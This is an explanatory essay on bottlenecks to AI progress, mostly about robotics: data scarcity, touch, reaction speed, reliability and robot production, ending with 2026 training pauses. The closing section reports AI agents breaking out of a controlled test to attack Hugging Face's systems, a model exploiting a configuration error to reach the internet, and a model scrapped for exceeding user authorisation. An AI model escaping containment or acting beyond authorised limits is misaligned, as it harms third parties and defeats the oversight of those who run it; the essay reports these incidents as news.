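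METR asked maintainers of ordinary software projects to review code changes that AI agents had written and that had passed automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half, according to a summary in METR's *Notes*. Automatic tests can show that a program gives the right output, but not that anyone would want to build on it. Until AI systems can judge that reliably, people have to read what they produce, and a hundred agents can produce far more than one person can read.

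### Are the human tasks shrinking?

People do less of the work of running experiments than they did a year ago. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest open-ended tasks reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points, gentic.news reports. Anthropic also says its staff can now state the goal for many engineering problems without specifying the method. These problems include much debugging, but a bug that silently spoils an experiment is harder to catch than one that crashes a program, because someone first has to suspect that the result is wrong.

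There is much less evidence on how well AI chooses problems, mainly the 13-point improvement in next-step decisions over five months at one company. No comparable series exists for choosing whole research directions, and one would be hard to produce because it can take years to learn whether a direction was good.

Long projects may change more suddenly. Suppose an agent gets through a day's work without needing help 90 per cent of the time, and that trouble on one day is independent of trouble on the next. It then finishes a 20-day project alone only 12 per cent of the time:

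0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

An agent with a 99 per cent chance of getting through each day without help would finish a month-long project of 20 working days alone 82 per cent of the time. Real agents can sometimes notice and repair their own mistakes, which raises that figure, but an early misjudgement can ruin everything that follows, which lowers it. Even so, a daily improvement that would barely show up on a test of short tasks could take an agent from needing a supervisor on almost every month-long project to needing one on fewer than one in five.

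## Why do robots lag behind digital AI?

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation, which Moravec shared, is that natural selection has had millions of years to refine the parts of the brain used for seeing, balancing and grasping, so people do these things without effort. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and people find it hard. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to program.

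Perception is no longer the obstacle it was in 1988. Programs can recognise faces, and robots can walk down stairs and do backflips. Progress on manual tasks has been much slower. AlphaGo needed a person to move its pieces. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up that makes AI models for robots, pointed out that language models could solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level but couldn't write down the answer with a pencil. Less than a year later, *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) described an experiment at Apple in which a general AI model controlled a robot arm, won a game of chess by moving the pieces itself, and put them away in drawers. This was a single, slow demonstration, but it suggests that the paradox is weakening for hands too.

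### From camera images to motor commands

Most current robot models are *vision-language-action models*, which produce a robot's next movement much as a chatbot produces the next piece of text. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) traces the boom in these models to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model it had trained on images and then on robot movements.

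*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example from Physical Intelligence. The system starts from an open Google model with 4 billion parameters, already trained on text and images. A smaller network, the action expert, turns that model's representation of the scene into movement. The inputs are images from a front camera and a camera on each wrist, the robot's current joint angles, and an instruction such as "open the fridge door". The output is a short sequence of joint positions. A simple control program drives the motors towards them at 20 or 50 steps a second, depending on the robot, and the model then uses new images to produce the next sequence.

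Developers get most of the training data from people. An operator steers the robot through a task by remote control, often hundreds of times, while a computer records the camera images and joint positions. The network learns to predict what the operator did next. Robots can also learn by trial and error or practise in a simulator. Physical Intelligence earlier used trial and error to train separate specialist models for making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. In the company's own tests, π0.7 matched all three, partly because it had learned from recordings of such specialists.

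It also learned from failures. A network that copies good and bad attempts alike ends up with a mediocre average of the two, so Ai and colleagues labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, its operators ask for a fast, top-quality attempt with no mistakes. This method makes use of recordings that other developers would have thrown away, which matters because robot data is scarce.

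### The 100,000-year data gap

Language models may be running short of human text, but robots never had a comparable supply to begin with. The roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images behind a modern vision-language model. The order of magnitude is easy to check. Somebody who read 250 words a minute and never stopped would get through about 13 trillion words in that time:

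250 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 100,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10^13

That is the same order of magnitude as the largest published training sets of 2024, which held more than 10 trillion tokens. The largest set of remote-control recordings that Goldberg knew of was about one year long. If developers kept adding one year of recordings every year, they would need 100,000 years to catch up.

Collection is unlikely to stay that slow. If the yearly amount doubled every year, robots would catch up in 17 years, or in six if it grew tenfold every year. A fleet of 100,000 robots working eight hours a day would need three years. But either people have to steer those robots, or the robots have to be useful enough for customers to pay for them. Goldberg recommends the second approach, and suggests starting with narrow jobs and using the data to move on to similar ones. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of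 data in four years from machines that sort parcels, though such data is of little use for teaching a robot to cook.

The comparison is also rough, because nobody knows how much data a general-purpose robot needs. A year of reading and a year of recorded movement may not teach the same amount, and children learn to use their hands in a few years.

Optimists hope to replace most robot recordings with video of people. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking, folding and stacking things. But video contains no motor commands, and he doesn't expect software to recover exact finger movements from two-dimensional images in the foreseeable future.

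Some developers try to avoid that step by training a *world-action model*, which predicts both how a scene will change and how the robot should move. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) describes one, LingBot-VA 2.0, that learned a range of everyday tasks from only 20 remote-control demonstrations of each. It beat the models its developers compared it with, and they credit its earlier training on video and action together. *World Action Agent* (2026) points out that world-action models still need some robot data to connect their predictions to motor commands.

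Physical Intelligence has also reported that robot models start to benefit from human video as they get larger. If that continues, companies can buy data much faster than robots can collect it. *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the humanoid maker Figure plans to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. If all of it went on wages of $20 an hour, it would buy 50 million hours, or about 5,700 years. Figure claims that its robots' success at chores rose sixfold after the first month. The importance of that rise depends on the starting point, since going from 2 to 12 per cent and going from 15 to 90 per cent are both sixfold increases.

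Data from one robot can also help another. Physical Intelligence had recordings of people folding laundry with a small, light pair of robot arms, but none with the UR5e, a longer and much heavier industrial arm. Its model π0.7 still folded T-shirts with a pair of UR5e arms. Operators of the small robot usually approached the cloth at an angle, but π0.7 gripped it from straight above, which suits the larger arms better. It did about as well as the company's most experienced operators did on their first attempt with the same arms. If this works generally, developers can pool recordings from many kinds of robot instead of starting again with each new one.

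### Contact and touch

Simulators could in principle give robots unlimited practice. They work well for flying and walking, but Goldberg calls them notoriously unreliable for handling objects. When a gripper closes on a glass, the result depends on tiny deformations, the exact points of contact and friction, which changes with microscopic roughness. An error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop the glass, so a simulation that looks perfect can still teach the wrong grip.

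World-action models partly address this, since they learn how objects behave from recordings rather than needing a programmer to write down the physics. A robot can also make up for an inaccurate model by watching what happens and correcting itself, as people do. Both remedies depend on noticing a mistake in time, and a camera may not detect that a glass is beginning to slip.

Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades and founded several robot companies, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that humanoid robots will not learn human dexterity from video because video leaves out touch. He describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took about four times as long. A human hand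 has about 17,000 receptors that sense light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip.

Brooks also explains why learning from data worked for speech and pictures. Engineers had spent a century learning how to record and transmit both so that people could still understand them, and machine learning started from those recordings. Nobody has a similar way to record and replay touch. Brooks concludes that a profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

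Part of this argument has already been tested. Brooks recommended a "Robot Olympics", a list of chores compiled by his colleague Benjie Holson that included spreading peanut butter and turning a sock the right way out. Holson had picked tasks he thought would defeat current methods because they seemed to need a sense of force or hands with many fingers. Three months after Brooks's essay, Physical Intelligence's robots had done the peanut butter, the sock and several other tasks using only cameras and two-fingered pincers. Holson admitted he had been wrong about what the tasks required, according to Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

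Touch is less essential than Brooks thought for jobs where a camera can see what the robot is doing. But the company fine-tuned its model for these chores, so its success at them is weak evidence of general dexterity. Vision also can't help when the objects are hidden, as in Brooks's example of reaching into a bag, recognising several objects by feel and pulling out the right one. The match experiment is consistent with both views, since the woman without feeling in her fingertips did eventually light the match. A robot without touch may be able to do many of the same jobs, but more slowly and dropping things more often.

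### General models take over the arm

Fine-tuning a general model to produce movements may weaken its ability to understand and reason, which is a reason to leave the model unchanged and let it control the robot through software. Bagherieh and colleagues did this with AMP1, a program that gives a general AI model camera images and lets it write code to move a robot arm. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and supplied no demonstrations and no ready-made skills for grasping or pushing.

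AMP1 attempted twelve tabletop tasks nine times each, using an arm with a two-fingered gripper, and succeeded in 104 of the 108 trials. On the same tasks, the world-action model FLUX 3 Action succeeded in 49 trials and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 in 30. Some tasks required working out an indirect method. When a bowl was too wide to grip, AMP1 pushed it until it hung over an edge and gripped it there. In a separate demonstration, AMP1 sorted metal brackets by weight without being able to feel which was heavier, by comparing them on a balance scale.

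The comparison somewhat favors AMP1. When the arm hit something and shut itself down, AMP1 could restart it and continue, but the other two models' trials ended. Without restarts, AMP1 succeeded in 94 trials, still nearly twice as many as FLUX. Apple's researchers also chose the tasks, several of which reward reasoning more than dexterity, and Physical Intelligence has released better models since π0.5, which dates from April 2025. Even so, the results are better evidence than most of what robot companies publish, because they come from counted trials on real hardware against named competitors.

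The other 2026 results come mainly from Physical Intelligence:

| Model | Task | Result | Human help during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | 12 tabletop tasks | 96% success | None |
| π0.7 | Folding T-shirts with arms new to folding | 80% success | None |
| π0.7 | Using an air fryer | 5% success | None |
| π0.7 | Using an air fryer | 95% success | Step-by-step instructions |
| π0.6 | Running a laundry robot at a dry cleaner's | Autonomous 92% of the time | People stepped in for the rest |

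The T-shirt figure comes from The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the air fryer figures from Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026), and the laundry figure from RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). The air fryer test was meant to show that π0.7 could combine old skills in a new task. But The Decoder found that π0.7's training data included a public dataset in which a different robot opens an air fryer and puts a bottle inside. Physical Intelligence accepts that with so much training data, it can hardly tell which tasks are new.

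Epoch AI regards the difficulty of transferring skills to new tasks and places as the main bottleneck in robotics. Most demonstrations show a robot that its makers have tuned for one task in one place, and Epoch AI advises against assuming that the skill carries over unless someone has shown that it does. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service that lets customers upload their own data and fine-tune a model for their application, which also suggests that skills don't transfer easily.

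AMP1 is the strongest evidence so far that this bottleneck could be overcome. It completed 35 per cent of the 120 simulated tasks in RoboLab-120 with Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, and 83 per cent with Opus 5.5. The best vision-language-action model scored 49 per cent on the same benchmark. AMP1's improvement came from a better general model and required no robot data collection. Progress in digital AI may therefore carry over to robots more directly than the data gap suggests.

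Goldberg advises combining machine learning with traditional engineering, but the useful amount of engineering seems to shrink as models improve. Bagherieh and colleagues gave their models optional routines that planned and carried out a grasp. The six weakest models improved, by up to 18 percentage points, but the four strongest got worse, by up to 7.5. A routine that retries without reporting a failure hides what went wrong from a model that could have fixed it. Engineering hasn't become unnecessary, since AMP1 still relies on conventional software to turn positions into joint movements.

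AMP1 can learn from practice too. Bagherieh and colleagues let it practise 42 simulated two-armed tasks, with up to 48 attempts at each, and keep notes and code from one attempt to the next. Its success rate on new arrangements of the same tasks rose from 26 to 84 per cent, although the model's weights never changed. They repeated the practice five times for each task and tested only the most successful run, so a robot that practised once would probably do worse. The notes also helped other models. Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, reached 20 per cent with notes from its own practice and 43 per cent with Opus's notes. One robot could therefore share what it has learned with a whole fleet by copying a file.

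### Reacting in time

AMP1's main weakness is that it is slow. Its successful trials took 280 seconds on average, with 69 seconds of arm movement and 211 seconds of model reasoning. All three systems put a cube and a banana in a bowl in every trial, but π0.5 took 26 seconds and AMP1 took 182.

A three-minute wait is tolerable when the banana stays where it is. But AMP1 can't change a movement after starting it, so it can't respond if an object slips or somebody moves the bowl. Vision-language-action models are small partly so that they can respond faster. Even they are too slow to compute every step separately, so a robot carries out one short sequence of movements while the model works out the next. Larger models make the problem worse unless developers find ways to run them faster. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes scaling robot models up to 552 billion parameters, more than 100 times the size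 of π0.7.

Bagherieh and colleagues expect the waiting to shrink, because the cost of a given level of AI capability has been falling about tenfold a year. Lower cost doesn't always mean more speed, but smaller models that match today's large ones would be both cheaper and faster. If thinking took a tenth of the time, the average trial would last 90 seconds. A robot could also save code that worked and rerun it without thinking, or a large model could train a small, fast one. Practice on simulated tasks has already halved how often AMP1 had to consult the model.

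For many jobs, speed matters less than it seems. Epoch AI estimates that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but a robot can work 20 hours a day. A robot three times slower would do 83 per cent of the work of a person on an eight-hour shift, and one ten times slower would do 25 per cent. A household robot that tidies up while everyone is out can be slower still, but some tasks, such as catching a falling cup, require fast reactions.

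### Hands, batteries and falls

Robot hands have a durability problem that better software can't fix. According to Brooks, nobody has built jointed fingers that are tough, strong and long-lasting enough for real industrial work. Factories still mostly use suction cups and parallel-jaw grippers, a design from the 1960s. The Robot Olympics results show that two jaws can do more than people thought, which makes better fingers less urgent, but a humanoid meant to use every human tool will need something closer to a hand.

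A robot that moves around has to carry its energy, while an arm bolted to a bench can run on mains power. If a mobile robot worked for two hours on a charge and then needed an hour to recharge, it could work at most 16 hours a day. Swappable batteries would avoid this downtime, but they would require extra batteries and a person or machine to change them.

Falls are a more serious problem for robots that walk. People have springy tendons and walk with little effort, but today's humanoids are stiff and keep their balance with powerful motors. If one trips, its legs can swing out with a lot of energy and hit whatever is nearby. Small humanoids are fairly safe to stand beside, but a robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass, so a limb moving at the same speed hits with eight times the energy. It also falls twice as far, so its whole body hits the ground with about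 16 times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-sized walking robot.

In the comments on Brooks's essay, a defender of Agility Robotics, which makes a walking robot called Digit, replied that factories can fence off humanoids as they do other industrial robots. The commenter also said that a version safe to work beside people was about 24 months away, but Brooks was sceptical of that date. Wheels avoid much of the danger, and he expects future "humanoids" to have them. Fences and wheels would be enough for many factories and warehouses, but not for a robot that helps an elderly person out of bed.

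### Why 95 per cent isn't enough

A robot that succeeds 95 per cent of the time looks almost finished in a demonstration. At work, it may need rescuing every few minutes. RoboHorizon reports that π0.6 packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. The table shows how often a robot working at that pace would fail at different success rates, and how many robots one person could look after if each failure took a minute to fix:

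| Success rate per item | Time between failures | Robots per human helper |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7 minutes | 7 |
| 99% | 36 minutes | 36 |
| 99.9% | 6 hours | 360 |

This calculation leaves out helpers' breaks and simultaneous robot failures, so the real numbers would be lower. But the pattern explains why companies put so much effort into the last few percentage points. Raising the success rate from 90 to 95 per cent halves the number of failures, and raising it from 99 to 99.9 per cent cuts the number tenfold.

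Remote helpers let companies put robots to work before they are fully reliable. Physical Intelligence says a customer told it that newer models had meant "less fatigue for our remote intervention team". The laundry robot that ran by itself 92 per cent of the time would have needed a person for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour day. Goldberg writes that Ambi's machines drop a parcel a few times an hour and that people help out. Ambi's totals, 100 million parcels in 22 machine-years, imply about 520 parcels an hour, so three drops an hour would be a success rate of about 99.4 per cent. That is good enough for parcels, because a person can easily pick up a dropped one, but a hospital could not use a robot that dropped one patient in 170.

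Small tests can't show whether a robot has reached such rates. With 104 successes in 108 trials, AMP1's true success rate on those tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 91 to 99 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts, its makers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. At 280 seconds each, those trials would take one arm almost ten days, not counting the time spent putting the objects back.

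## How long could the lag in robotics last, and would it hold back superintelligence?

Even a robot that almost never failed would replace little human labour at first, because its maker would have to build millions of copies and customers would have to rearrange factories, warehouses and homes around them. Robots can therefore trail digital AI in skill, numbers and adoption. These delays partly overlap. A company can build factories while its robots are still clumsy, and a software update can add skills to robots that customers already own. AMP1, the robot-control program tested at Apple, more than doubled its success rate on simulated tasks when researchers gave it a newer Claude model.

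Digital AI has a much smaller production problem, because a company can run a newly trained model on chips it already has.

### How many robots are there?

Factories worldwide used about 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59 per cent of them in China. Most industrial robots are arms that repeat a programmed movement.

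Humanoids are far rarer, and estimates of their number differ by more than a factor of two. In *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), the IFR puts sales of full-size humanoids in 2025 at about 7,000. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000. Size probably explains part of the gap, because the IFR counts only robots taller than 140 centimetres and the G1, the mass-market model of the Chinese company Unitree, is about 130. Unitree had built roughly 18,000 two-legged humanoids by August 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). American companies make far fewer. Tesla, Figure and Agility Robotics each shipped about 150 in 2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's Unitree ships more than 5,500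 humanoid robots in 2025* (2026).

The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, 3.7 times as many as a year before, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *China Takes 97% of H1 Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). At that rate, shipments double about every six months.

But many of these robots do no productive work. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, said that research institutions and companies collecting training data bought many of the 2025 machines, and that carmakers are trying out humanoids in "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" (Reuters, *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, 2026). This kind of demand can disappear. Unitree's revenue more than quadrupled in 2025 (China Daily, *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector*,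 2026), but rose only 49 per cent in the first half of 2026. The company blamed the slowdown on its larger size, cooler enthusiasm and stronger competition (The Standard, *Unitree swings to profit of 274m yuan in H1*, 2026).

### Nine doublings

Suppose the world needs about 8 million humanoid robots, 500 times the 16,000 that manufacturers built in 2025. Reaching that number takes about nine doublings (2^9 = 512), or nine years at one doubling a year and four and a half at two. If production doubles at a steady rate, the fleet grows at about the same rate, ignoring robots that wear out.

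Denain and Rivière collected growth rates for robots and for goods that countries suddenly needed in wartime. Converted into doubling times, some of them are:

| Product | Doubling time of yearly output | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| American tanks, Second World War | 5.6 months | 4.2 years |
| Humanoids, 2022–2025 | 6 months | 4.5 years |
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 8 months | 6 years |
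| Four-legged robots, 2022–2025 | 10 months | 7.5 years |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 13 months | 10 years |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 16 months | 12 years |
| Robot arms, 2022–2025 | 98 months | 74 years |

Denain and Rivière warn against trusting the trend for humanoids, since going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. The wartime rates show what industry can do when funding is not a constraint, but they depended on governments that could convert car factories to weapons production. However, robots able to do most manual work might attract even more investment than a war.

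A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Robot makers would also run short of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. Current production of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if none went to other uses. Suppliers can expand because making reducers doesn't require clean rooms, as making chips does. Building and staffing enough factories is manageable. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take floor space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas plants and between 40,000 and 120,000 workers.

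They then imagine that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and that makers spend much of 2028 building capacity. They consider an output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would require unusual luck. Billions of people do physical work, so even 10 million robots a year would replace only a small part of it for some time.

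Useful robots don't have to be humanoids. Factories already install nearly 40 industrial robots for every humanoid made worldwide, and a pair of arms on a wheeled base could do many jobs. Using these simpler robots could shorten the delay in production, although their arms need precision reducers too.

### The example of self-driving cars

In 2007, six driverless cars finished a 60-mile course through a mock city in a race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Google began its self-driving project two years later, and in 2015 one of its cars drove a blind man through Austin with nobody else in the car. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. At the end of 2025 it had roughly 2,500 cars, fewer than one in 100,000 vehicles on American roads.

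Self-driving took 13 years to go from an impressive demonstration to a public service in one city, and another five to reach a few thousand cars. But growth was fast once the service worked. Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025. Robots could likewise take a long time to become skilled and then spread more quickly.

Robots have some advantages over self-driving cars. Mistakes such as dropping a parcel are rarely fatal, and a factory owner can run a robot behind a fence without needing permission to use public roads. Robots can also draw on general AI models that didn't exist for most of Waymo's history. They also have a powerful backer in China, whose plan for 2026 to 2030 puts robotics at the centre of its industrial system, according to the IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

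In other ways, robots are harder to deploy than driverless cars. Waymo could add sensors and a computer to cars that manufacturers already built by the million, while humanoid makers still lack a durable hand. Driving is also a single job, done with a steering wheel and two pedals, while manual work includes thousands. The IFR lists missing safety standards, high training and maintenance costs, and the lack of a strong business case among the reasons customers hold back. Robots will probably spread much sooner in warehouses, where one task repeats all day, than in homes or hospitals.

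### What digital AGI could speed up

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much Claude helps people program robots. In August 2025, Anthropic split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Claude took about half as long on the tasks.

Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch: Phase two*, gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop and approved its commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the times were:

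| Who did the programming | Total time |
|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes |
| People with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | Under 10 minutes |

This is the source of the claim that Claude became about 20 times faster at robotics within a year. The comparison is between one model and a team of four beginners, and most of the tasks were ordinary programming, such as connecting to a camera or detecting the ball in its images. Opus 4.7 could get the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the start, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back. No human team had managed that with a program either, though a researcher with more robotics experience later did. The experiment also left out the hardest part of control, working out how each motor should move. Even so, it is good evidence that AI can take over much of the programming that now requires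 a specialist, and Anthropic had made no special effort to train its models for robotics.

Digital AGI could also design better hands and write more accurate simulators, but somebody would have to build and test the hands. Testing whether a hand can survive a million grasps, at one every two seconds, takes 23 days, however fast the designer thinks. A company could test a thousand designs at once, but only after making a thousand hands. AI would therefore speed up the thinking in robot development more than the machining and durability testing.

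Until robots can do the physical work, people could do it under AI direction. An AI system could watch through a worker's camera, explain the next step and catch mistakes, so that a beginner could do some of the work of an experienced electrician. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* treats this as the first stage of a rapid expansion of industry, and argues that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

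That seems optimistic. Suppose half of all workers now do mainly cognitive work, and they all move to physical jobs once AI takes over their old ones. The physical workforce would double, but each worker would still have to produce five times as much as before. Better instructions might provide part of that increase, but most would have to come from more and better machines, which take time to build. A smaller gain could still matter a lot for particular projects. If AI companies needed more electricians for their data centres, for instance, they could train them much faster.

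### When robots build robots

In the next stage described in *The Industrial Explosion*, robots replace the human workers, and factories and their robots together build copies of themselves about once a year. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar figure from data on American industry. It uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to estimate how much steel, machinery and electricity it takes to produce more of the same. The growth rate is then calculated by assuming that robots do all the work and industry reinvests what it makes. For example, if mines, factories and robots worth $100 billion produce another $100 billion worth in a year, after replacing what wore out, the system doubles in a year.

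In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder estimates roughly one doubling a year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. He doesn't think a scarcity of raw materials would be a hard barrier.

The calculation is useful for estimating how fast an economy that needs no human labour could grow at most, but not when such an economy could begin. Averages across an industry may also hide a slow step. If a chip factory takes two years to build and the number of factories is to double every year, three new factories must be built for each existing one in those two years. The suppliers of the most specialised machines would have to grow just as fast.

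In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for the economy doubling in as little as a week, and how natural resources would limit such growth. Growth that fast would come at a much later stage and would probably require a different technology. The final stage in *The Industrial Explosion* relies on microscopic machines that can build almost anything physically possible, and nobody knows how to make them. The annual doubling is more useful here because it assumes present physical technology. Even at that rate, a fleet of 8 million robots would need seven years to reach a billion.

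### How long might the lag last?

Forecasts about robots are hard to compare because they date different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| IFR | Factories install 806,000 industrial robots in a year | 2029 |
| Bank of America | Makers ship 1.2 million humanoids | 2030 |
| Denain and Rivière | Makers reach an output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year | Three years after robots can do most manual work |
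| Rodney Brooks | A humanoid with even minimal dexterity makes a profit | After 2035 |

Only Brooks's forecast is about skill, and the level of skill it specifies is low. None of the four gives a date for robots that match people at most physical work, so none gives a length for the lag behind digital AGI. Forecasts of AGI can also obscure the lag, because if a forecaster's definition includes physical work, the date may depend more on robots' physical skill than on reasoning.

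Bank of America's forecast and Brooks's could both be right, since customers might buy a million humanoids for research, entertainment or very simple jobs. But Reuters reports that the bank also expects makers to ship 90,000 in 2026. If Smart Analytics Global's count is right, makers would have to ship nearly four times as many in the second half of the year as in the first to reach that total.

Denain and Rivière's scenario lets us roughly estimate a minimum lag. Even if digital AGI solved robot skill on the day it arrived, ordinary manufacturers would take about three years to reach an output of a few million humanoids a year. If skill took another five years, the lag would be eight years. Denain and Rivière leave out superintelligent managers and robots that help build robots, either of which could shorten the lag. They also assume enormous demand and nearly unlimited money, without which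 the lag would be longer.

### Does superintelligence need robots?

Research on AI software needs hardly any robots, since it happens on computers and the few technicians who replace broken parts in a data centre can be human. In the worked case where progress accelerates, with a return to research of 1.2, software becomes about a thousand times as efficient in two and a half years. Even if production of humanoid robots doubled every six months, it would grow only 32-fold in that time. Superintelligence could therefore arrive while robots are still scarce and fairly clumsy.

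People can also do physical work while robots are scarce. They already build chip factories and power stations, and the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year with almost no help from humanoid robots. The lag would hold back superintelligence only if the transition needed chips, electricity or experiments faster than people could provide them.

Forethought roughly estimates the chance that progress accelerates at about 50 per cent if AI automates only software research, about 75 per cent if AI also does the research and design work behind chips, and about 90 per cent if AI and robots take over chip production too. On these figures, acceleration depends on robots in about 15 cases out of 100. In those cases the transition would be slow to start, because it would have to wait for capable robots and then for the factories they built.

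Laboratory science is a more serious difficulty, because superintelligence has to excel in virtually every field. An AI system without robots could still outperform the large group of experts in DeepMind's definition if it had the same technicians they would need. But the definition also requires the AI to finish in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. If a ten-year project in biology includes five years of waiting for cells to grow and animals to age, the AI can't finish it in one year, however fast it thinks. Robots would help only a little, since they can run more experiments at once but can't make a mouse age faster. The AI would have to learn the same thing from fewer or shorter experiments.

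Some of this evidence could appear before digital AGI does. A transition without robots would look more likely if a company's algorithms kept improving at the same pace while a delayed data centre kept it from adding chips, or if AI systems got much better at predicting the results of laboratory experiments without a matching increase in laboratory data. The bottleneck would look more serious if each construction delay slowed the next model, or if AI systems proposed thousands of promising drugs and materials that then waited years to be tested. In the second case, the reason for the wait would matter, because more robots could make up for a shortage of technicians but couldn't speed up slow chemical reactions.

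## Could governments, companies or the public slow the transition?

A company that has the chips, data and ideas to train a better model can still decide not to, and a government can forbid it. This bottleneck differs from the others because the people who create it can also remove it. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their most advanced training in 2026, but so far only for a matter of weeks.

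### What stopped in 2026

In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that it paused training again on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a configuration error and reached the internet. Anthropic's delay in training its next model didn't follow an incident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company first wanted better security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match its developers' intentions).

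| Company | What stopped | For how long | What continued or restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | 2 weeks | Smaller-scale training and evaluation resumed first |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller runs went ahead |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Training restarted on 1 October |
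| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least 6 weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research continues |

During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company fixed the flaws and now trains its frontier models without internet access. It announced the restart about three weeks afterwards. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised (Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026)).

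OpenAI's two pauses total 25 days, about 7 per cent of a year, and the first stopped only part of the company's training. Anthropic has postponed one training run, and Amodei expects smaller-scale research to make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. These moves could slow research for longer than the postponement does.

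These delays are small compared with the recent acceleration. If Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as it used to, as METR estimates, even a complete six-week stop would lose only twelve weeks of progress at the old pace, while a year at the doubled pace would add an extra 52 weeks.

Outsiders also have to rely on the companies' own accounts for much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start. The blog's author still believes Anthropic postponed something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including new flagship models in September and November.

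### Calls for a slower pace

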